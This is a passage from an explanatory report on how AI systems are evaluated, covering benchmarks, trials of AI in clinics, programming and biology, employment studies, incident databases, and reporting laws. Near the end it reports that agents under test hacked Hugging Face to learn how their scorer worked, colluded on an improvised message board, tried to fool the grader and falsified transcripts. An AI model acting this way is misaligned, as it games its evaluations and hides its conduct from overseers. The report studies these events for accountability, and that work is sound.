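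Epoch tested six models again in November, including two newer versions of the October leaders. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, and that no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. Models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason for people to do the grading.

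The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. An overall index can hide differences between kinds of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164. The index also relies on benchmarks, and models generally did better on Epoch's well-defined tasks than on its open-ended ones.

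A gap in the share of requirements met can also understate the gap in how often a task is fully completed. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and the model's chance of meeting each one doesn't depend on whether it meets the others. At 82% per requirement, it would meet all ten about 14% of the time, and at 65%, about 1%. In practice, failures tend to cluster, so both figures would probably be higher.

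Epoch's test is small and covers the work of one organisation. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% interval around the average gap over 11 tasks would extend about 17 points either way. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test difficult, but it makes it less surprising that no model passed any of the remaining tasks.

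Other tests of professional work rank the models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, though in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider it poor at software engineering. The differing rankings could both be right. A law firm would learn more from the legal tasks in GDPx than from Epoch's graphics, and more still from grading the models on its own documents.

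The Remote Labor Index measures the share of paid freelance projects on which human judges rate an AI system's work at least as good as a professional's. It gives no partial credit. The best system scored 2.5% when the index was released, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The later systems had stronger harnesses as well as newer models, so the rise does not measure improvement in the models alone.

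### Choosing a method

The three methods measure different things, and a hospital replacing the model in its patient chatbot could use all of them. Votes from patients would show which model's replies they prefer, which neither of the other methods measures. A panel of the hospital's own nurses could grade complete conversations and catch a pleasant reply that leaves out an urgent warning. If the hospital also wanted the model to maintain its booking software, the time horizon would show roughly how long a programming job to try giving it. Only the time horizon has a scale that can track progress over many years, because the length of a task stays fixed while rival models and professional standards change.

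The methods also differ in how much work they take. Collecting votes takes almost no extra work once a site has enough visitors. METR needs at least one to two weeks and about 1,000 runs for a time-horizon evaluation, and it does not promise to cover every model. Experts must spend time grading every new answer, so Epoch can test only a few models on a few tasks.

### When to test a released model again

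Capability tends to jump when someone changes a model's configuration, so a fixed timetable suits capability tests less well than nightly fault checks. A deployer should repeat the relevant tests before it connects a model to new tools, gives it wider permissions or much more compute, changes its harness, or trains it further. It should run the old and new configurations on the same tasks, or it may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model, as a reader could have done with GPT-5's rise from 138 to 214 minutes.

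Some tests still have to follow the calendar, because outsiders can find a better way to use a model without telling the developer. The right interval depends on how close the model is to a level that would change a decision. If a score has to double several times to reach a threshold, and better tools and methods double it every d months, the time left is

T = d × log₂(threshold/current score)

Suppose a company would add stronger safeguards when its model's horizon reaches 16 hours. If the horizon is now 4 hours and the doubling time d is six months, the model would reach the threshold in a year. But if the confidence interval for the current horizon extends to 8 hours, the company should plan for the model to reach the threshold in six months, and test earlier than that to leave time to act.

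The six months here is an assumption. METR's doubling times can't replace it, because they compare each new model with earlier ones and don't measure how fast a single model improves through better use. To measure d, evaluators would have to keep running the same model on the same tasks with the best harness at the time, which is possible only while the model remains available. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, it remeasured only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

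## How are effects on people and work measured?

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but a hospital that gives its patients a chatbot also wants to know whether they get better care than they would have without it. Evaluators can't observe the same patient both with and without the chatbot over the same period, so they have to estimate the missing outcome, called the counterfactual, from other people or another period.

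Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't can be misleading. Suppose programmers who use AI finish a typical task in four hours and the others take six. If the AI users are more experienced and would have needed only five hours without it, AI saves one hour and experience explains the other. In general,

observed difference = effect of AI + difference that would have existed anyway

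A randomised trial assigns AI to people by chance, so the last term is zero on average. The A/B tests that developers run on new versions also use random assignment, but they usually compare two versions of an AI system, so they don't show whether either version is better than no AI.

If a trial isn't possible, researchers can compare groups that gain access at different times. Suppose one clinic gets an AI tool in March and another has to wait until September. Between February and August, the error rate falls from 30% to 24% at the first clinic and from 32% to 30% at the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

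(24 − 30) − (30 − 32) = −4 percentage points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the first clinic would also have improved by 2 points without the tool. Researchers can check whether the two clinics were improving at the same rate before March, but the clinics might still have diverged later without the tool. If the hospital gave the tool first to its most energetic manager, that manager's other reforms may explain part of the 4 points. The hospital could avoid this problem by choosing the order of the rollout at random.

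When researchers have only records of who used AI and what happened to them, they can compare users with non-users of similar age, experience and occupation. The two groups may still differ in ways the records don't show, such as how keen people are to improve their work.

### Members of the public asking for medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a particular medical problem. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache on a night out. Participants listed the conditions they might have and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some were randomly assigned to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet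 search or their own knowledge.

| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Significantly better than people using the models |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference from people using the models |

Just under half of the control group named a relevant condition, compared with about a third of the people using models. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high.

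The researchers found that information was lost at two points. First, models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the person never added more. Second, about half of the correct suggestions were missing from people's final answers. Models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

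The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without people did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which people using them scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, much as PatientAgentBench does. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and different scenarios were difficult for them than for people.

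The participants were not ill, and each received £2.25. A frightened person might describe symptoms less clearly, or might take more care over the answer. The study is also better evidence about naming conditions than about getting the right care, because the models themselves chose the right course of action only 56% of the time. Better communication alone would still have left many people with the wrong advice.

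### Clinicians with an AI safety net

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during each visit. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow light for a moderate concern, and a red alert that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

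*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an AI decision-support tool that covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic had the tool. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had it rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

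These figures measure the combined effect of the tool and Penda's campaign to get officers to use it. In the first month, officers with the tool left nearly as many serious alerts unresolved as officers in the control group, for whom the tool ran in the background without displaying its alerts. The effect grew after Penda appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed officers how they compared with their peers. A clinic that only installed the software might gain much less.

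The doctors could also judge only what the officers wrote down. If an alert prompts an officer to record an examination they would have done anyway, the notes improve without any change in care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

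In a later trial focused on patients, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure in the AI group were 0.77 times those in the control group, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

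The direction changed because the two groups were split differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If treatment fails more often at that clinic for other reasons, the raw figures make AI look worse than it is. Neither comparison shows a clear effect. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

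The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. With a failure rate of 2% and about 4,700 patients in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a fall of more than a third. That calculation treats the patients as independent, but each officer saw about 91 of them. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the results of patients seen by the same officer would nearly halve the information in the trial.

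Several other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Officers in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they learned. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some of the control group may already have learned from the tool. Korom and colleagues had found that officers with AI Consult gradually triggered fewer red alerts. Many officers also did not take the tool's advice. The panel considered 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 20% of them in full.

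The notes improved, as in the first study. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about $0.15 per patient, while running the model cost $0.04. Together, the studies provide good evidence that the tool improves clinicians' notes and decisions, but they don't yet clearly show that patients recover better.

Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer in Nairobi who credits the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant. A specialist confirmed the defect, and the child may need surgery. "That child would have just gone home," she said. She may be right, but a single case has no control group, and a delayed diagnosis might have caused no visible harm for months.

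### Programmers who think they are faster

In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, it randomly decided whether they could use AI. Every developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers largely cancelled out. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

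Participants were wrong even about the direction of the effect. A company that had only surveyed its programmers would have concluded that AI was saving them a fifth of their time.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and over 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by then, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

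METR's main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the time overall. But if developers hold back half of the tasks where AI helps, the trial will show a saving of only 17%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The first trial had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes leaving out tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

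Time became harder to measure because developers worked on other things while an agent was running. Some said the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and testing, depended on whether they could use AI, so the times did not always measure the same work. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

METR is considering several alternatives, each with a weakness. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept working without AI, but they would reveal little about long projects. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop people from choosing convenient ones, but the tasks might not resemble their real work. Randomly assigning developers, rather than tasks, to AI or no AI would put off those who refuse to give up AI, and would need more participants for the same precision.

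Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's impressions. In METR's May 2026 survey of AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean taking 67% less time. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Respondents differed from the trial participants and had newer tools, so the figures could be right, but the first trial is a good reason to doubt them.

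### How much does AI help novices?

Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Safety researchers use them to find out whether AI could help someone with little training do something dangerous, such as making a virus.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a study in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, the novices worked alone on tasks that represent the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to identify the materials they needed.

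The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it 2.6-fold, so a safety agency could not use this result to exclude a doubling of the risk.

Partial progress is more informative because more participants achieved it. Those with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When growing cells, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, though the difference just missed statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

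Models were good at step-by-step instructions but often produced incorrect DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the study, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it was helping.

The comparison group determines what "uplift" means. This trial measured how much AI helps people who already have the internet, so it doesn't show how much AI would help someone with no other source. It also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who might recognise a wrong sequence and ask again.

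Computer-based studies are easier to run than laboratory studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study that recruited 57 novices to answer biology questions and carry out programming tasks taken from existing benchmarks. Such a study can show whether people get correct information from a model, but not whether they can then do laboratory work such as keeping cells alive.

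### Employment studies that disagree

Nobody can randomly assign AI to countries or occupations, so labour economists mostly compare groups that are more exposed to it with groups that are less exposed. An occupation is highly exposed if AI can do, or already does, many of its tasks.

Four recent American studies used three kinds of data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records for millions of workers. A March 2026 Anthropic report and *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a government survey of households. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) used 34.8 million job advertisements.

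| Study | What it measured | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment up to June 2026 | For workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations, 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones; no comparable gap for experienced workers |
| Anthropic | Unemployment and new jobs since the release of ChatGPT | No clear rise in unemployment; a 14% drop in the rate at which people aged 22–25 start jobs in exposed occupations, barely significant |
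| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026 | No significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees |
| Tsyvinski | Job advertisements by listed companies | Slower growth at companies more exposed to AI agents, mainly in advertisements for non-senior jobs |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. If graduates who can't find programming jobs teach or go back to university instead, employment of young programmers falls while unemployment stays the same. The studies also agree that any effect is concentrated early in people's careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to reduced hiring, and find no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

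Researchers disagree more on whether AI is making it harder for young people to find work at all. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. Including these graduates added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026. Fairlie and Wu suggest that earlier studies may conflict because they covered a period when few workplaces used AI much.

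The 19% gap may also overstate job losses, because each worker who moves from an exposed occupation to a less exposed one counts twice, shrinking the first group and enlarging the group used for comparison. Suppose each group has 1,000 young workers and 50 move from the exposed group to the other. Employment is then 950 in exposed occupations and 1,050 in the others, a gap of almost 10% even though nobody is out of work.

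AI may not explain the whole gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates, and it has widened from the 16% reported in the November 2025 version of the study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early, descriptive indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

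In the same payroll data, employers adjusted how many young people they employed but mostly left base pay alone. A study that looked only at wages could therefore miss the change.

Tsyvinski measures exposure more indirectly, by how closely a company's share price follows the weekly use of AI agents. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher before the release of Claude Code 2.0 had 4.7% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months. But a share price also reflects other expectations about a company, which may also affect its hiring. A company can also advertise fewer jobs without employing fewer people, for example if fewer of its staff leave.

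### Effects that no comparison group escapes

These methods measure differences between groups, so they miss anything that affects both groups equally. Anthropic estimates that its method could detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point in exposed occupations relative to the others. If unemployment rose by five points in every occupation, the method would not detect the increase.

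Randomised trials of individuals have a related weakness. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and researchers give half of them an AI system that improves their applications. If 60 of the people with AI and 40 of the others get jobs, the trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points. But the people with AI gained at the expense of the control group. If all 200 used AI, there would still be only 100 jobs, and the gain would disappear.

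The error can also go the other way. If AI makes software much cheaper, new businesses may start and hire people who never use AI. A trial comparing programmers with and without AI would not count those jobs.

Randomising whole towns would capture some of these effects, because people mostly compete for jobs near home. But researchers would need many towns, and a model that anyone can use online reaches all of them at once. To measure effects on an entire economy, they have to compare it with its own past or with other countries, where much else differs too.

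### Why results go out of date

People take longer to recruit, treat and follow up than models take to replace.

| Study | Data collected | Published | AI used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | August to October 2024 | February 2026 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
| Agweyu and colleagues | April to July 2025 | Summer 2026 | GPT-4o |
| Hong and colleagues | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | Leading models of mid-2025 |

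OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in the same month that Bean and colleagues' study appeared. A hospital can't use the study's numbers to predict how its patients would do with a 2026 model. The findings about the causes of failure should stay relevant for longer. People will probably go on leaving out symptoms they think unimportant, although a newer model may be better at asking about them.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) points out that users' prompts and expectations also keep changing as they gain experience with a model. A one-week trial therefore measures how beginners use the tool, while a longer one may capture both better use and growing dependence.

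The baseline that AI is compared against also changes over time. Many search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so a control group told to search the web as usual may be using AI. Programmers who have relied on agents for a year may be slower without them than they used to be, which would increase the measured benefit of AI even if nobody got any faster with it.

One remedy is to keep a trial going as the model changes. AI Consult can run on any suitable model, so each time Penda considers an upgrade, it could randomly assign officers to the current model or the new one to see which works better. Penda would still need some officers to work without visible alerts to learn whether either model is better than none, and withholding alerts becomes harder to justify as evidence of a benefit grows.

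### Choosing outcomes with the people affected

A trial can measure an outcome well even if that outcome matters little to the people involved. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled on the best main outcome for a tool that helps with every kind of illness. METR measured the time developers took, although some of them said the quality of their work also differed with and without AI.

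Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, propose choosing outcomes with the people who will live with the system. Their framework, from the proceedings of a 2026 conference, has six stages, which they illustrate with a chatbot for schools:

1. Contextualize. Evaluators ask teachers, school leaders and the community what they hope for and fear. One worry might be that teachers and students will let the chatbot make decisions that they should make themselves.
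2. Identify. Evaluators turn the worry into something observable, such as whether teachers still review the chatbot's material, and choose methods for studying it.
3. Represent. They run trials with a varied group of teachers and include people who don't use AI, since it can affect them too.
4. Compare. They measure how often teachers check AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes, and examine this alongside chatbot transcripts and students' results.
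5. Learn. They discuss the findings with participants and explain them in plain language to those who have to decide.
6. Extend. They keep monitoring students, classrooms, schools and the district, and revise the measures as use changes.

The framework separates a system's immediate outputs from the changes in daily behaviour that follow, and from longer-term effects such as what students learn over several years. For example, an accurate quiz is a good output, but if teachers stop reading the quizzes, that change in behaviour may affect learning long before it appears in exam results.

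Schwartz and colleagues illustrate the process but do not test it, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions than a simpler trial. The process also doesn't, by itself, show what would have happened without the AI system. For example, teachers might check fewer quizzes because their classes have grown, and only a comparison with similar schools could separate that from the chatbot's effect. The framework allows for comparison groups, but many organisations would struggle to pay for the interviews, trials and years of monitoring.

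A single organisation may not have the data to measure an outcome, even when everyone agrees on which outcome to measure. For example, patients might care most about whether a chatbot's advice gets them treated in time, but the company that runs the chatbot has the conversations and hospitals have the treatment records. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, warn that this kind of split may limit monitoring of health outcomes. Unless someone can link the two sets of records lawfully and with enough privacy, evaluators will have to recruit patients and ask them what happened.

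## What can incident reports show?

Incident reports can reveal failures too rare to appear in a trial, but only if somebody notices the failure, connects it with the AI system and reports it.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. In a near miss, harm almost happens but something prevents it. A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm. Suppose a hospital's chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a medicine. If a patient takes that dose and falls ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist spots the mistake first, it is a near miss. If a tester finds that the chatbot makes this mistake before any patient has asked it about a dose, it is a hazard.

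Three public collections make these distinctions differently. The AI Incident Database is a non-profit archive that began in 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of incidents and hazards. Researchers at MIT run the AI Incident Tracker, which sorts incidents by the categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
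|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | An alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly | Whatever the AI Incident Database accepts |
| Near miss | Counts as an incident | Falls under hazards, because no harm occurred | Counts as an incident |
| Hazard | Kept separate, as an "issue" | Recorded if it could plausibly lead to an incident | Left out |
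| How a report enters | Anyone can submit one, usually a news article, and editors check it and match it to an incident | Software collects news articles, picks out the relevant ones and groups them by event | A language model labels the database's incidents by risk, cause and severity |

The overdose that the pharmacist caught would be an incident in the first collection and a hazard in the second, so the two collections' totals are not comparable. Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. The AI Incident Database groups all reports of an event in one entry, and its editors can file similar later events involving the same system as variants of the original incident.

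All three collections depend heavily on journalists. A strange failure at a famous company may get dozens of articles, while a wrong dose at a small clinic, where the records are confidential, may get none. Coverage also changes as people get used to a problem. If a type of failure doubles from 1,000 cases a year to 2,000, but the share that reaches the news falls from 10% to 4%, the number of reported cases will drop from 100 to 80. The MIT tracker can't independently confirm a trend in the AI Incident Database, because it uses the same incidents. Searches of public forums can find harms that journalists ignore, though they miss people who don't post.

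### From a count to a rate

Suppose a database has 30 reports about chatbot A, which people used 10 million times, and 10 reports about chatbot B, which people used 1 million times. A has more reports in total, but B has more per million uses (10, compared with 3 for A). Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference in rates, since the 95% intervals run from about 2.0 to 4.3 for A and from 4.8 to 18.4 for B.

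Unequal reporting could still explain it, because

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose A is a free app whose users report 5% of its failures, while B runs in hospitals whose staff report half. A then had 600 failures, or 60 per million uses, and B had 20, or 20 per million, so A is worse again. With the same numbers of reports and uses, A has the higher failure rate whenever its reporting rate is less than 30% of B's.

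Evaluators can estimate the share of failures that get reported by grading a random sample of conversations and checking which failures somebody had reported. This works for common failures, but at 60 failures per million conversations, they would have to grade nearly 700,000 conversations to find 40 failures. Another method compares two reporting channels. If pharmacists report 20 failures, patients report 15, and 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15/5 = 60. The estimate assumes that the channels are independent. If both pharmacists and patients are more likely to notice severe failures, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

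### What to record from the start

Companies that test self-driving cars have reported their failures to regulators for years, and people often use these reports to rank the companies. Lin, Guo and colleagues argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that the reports can't support such rankings by themselves, because regulators collected them for other purposes.

California used to require companies testing automated vehicles to report their test mileage and disengagements, when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble may have more disengagements and fewer crashes than a rival whose drivers wait longer. Companies also choose different routes and vehicles, and the California reports left out simulations, private roads and testing in other states.

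The US road safety agency collects reports of crashes instead. Crashes are closer to what people care about, but the data lack the exposure figures needed to turn counts into rates. Some companies also learn of more crashes than others, and several reports may describe the same crash.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, could calculate crash rates because it had its own mileage records. Kusano and colleagues compared its crash rates over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than raw counts, though the result depends on whether the human drivers faced similar roads and conditions. The comparison also provides little evidence about deaths, because human drivers in the United States have only about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95%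 confidence that its rate was lower.

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators start with the claim they want to make and state what data would support it, in what they call an evaluation contract. Developers then need to collect those data from the first day, because they may be impossible to recover later. For a hospital that wants to know whether a new chatbot causes fewer dangerous errors than the old one, this would include:

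- the number of conversations with each version, including its instructions and tools
- the patients' ages and types of complaint, since a version used mainly for minor ailments has fewer chances to do serious harm
- what counts as a dangerous error, who can report one, and when those rules changed
- which patients somebody followed up, so that "no harm found" is distinguishable from "nobody checked"

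If the hospital keeps only the conversations that led to complaints, it cannot calculate the rate. But detailed records of every patient create privacy risks, so the hospital may prefer to keep counts by age and complaint instead of full conversations. Lin and colleagues have not tested their proposal on a real system. They point out that the company with the best data usually has an interest in the result, so outsiders need enough information to check its definitions and comparisons.

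### Legal duties to report

Some developers now have a legal duty to report the worst incidents. The table shows the rules in the EU and California as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | In practice, 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
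| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of such models that signed its safety chapter | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harms | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |

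Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the AI Act's four kinds of serious incident: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The system can cause the harm directly or indirectly, but a near miss doesn't count. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the developer must report as soon as it has established that a causal link between the system and the incident exists or is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after the developer or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) sets out the shorter deadlines for some incidents.

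Most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, including Article 73, which is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed that summer. But that chapter contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and *Article 113* now delays those rules until December 2027 and August 2028, so until then Article 73 has in effect no systems to cover. Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the delayed requirements. The Commission had not published its final guidance by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

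Even after those dates, the reports will have gaps. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in 2026, leave it largely unchanged and never have to report under Article 73. Most reports will go to the authorities of the country where the incident happened, but under the European Union's amending law, many companies that build both the model and the system will report to the EU's AI Office instead. Anyone counting incidents will need to combine these records without counting the same event twice.

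Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to the most capable general-purpose models. It requires their developers to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The article sets no number of days, so the deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice. Developers that follow the code update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

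California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or injury, one from a loss of control of a model and the other from someone stealing, altering or gaining access to its weights. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

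These summaries will be useful for spotting new kinds of incident, but they will be difficult to turn into rates. If the number of reported incidents rises from 5 to 10, models may have become more dangerous, developers may have run twice as many of them, or developers may have become better at noticing deception.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Counting incidents does little to explain why they happened, so investigators reconstruct individual cases in detail. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes an inquiry by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers and examined about 1,300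 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They wrongly believed that it would also check their transcripts for cheating, and some experimented with falsifying the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained fake entries, all small. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers, and they could have got full marks by submitting them.

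METR got better evidence by repeatedly asking for more. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. To check whether any were missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. It estimates it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

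The investigators could not themselves search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also shut off from its own researchers. The agreement excluded the security damage, the safeguards, OpenAI's planned fixes and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full inquiry, which could take weeks or months, should trace the root causes and judge whether the fixes would work.

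OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

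The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the model lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed if the model had.

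### Anthropic's study of its own incidents

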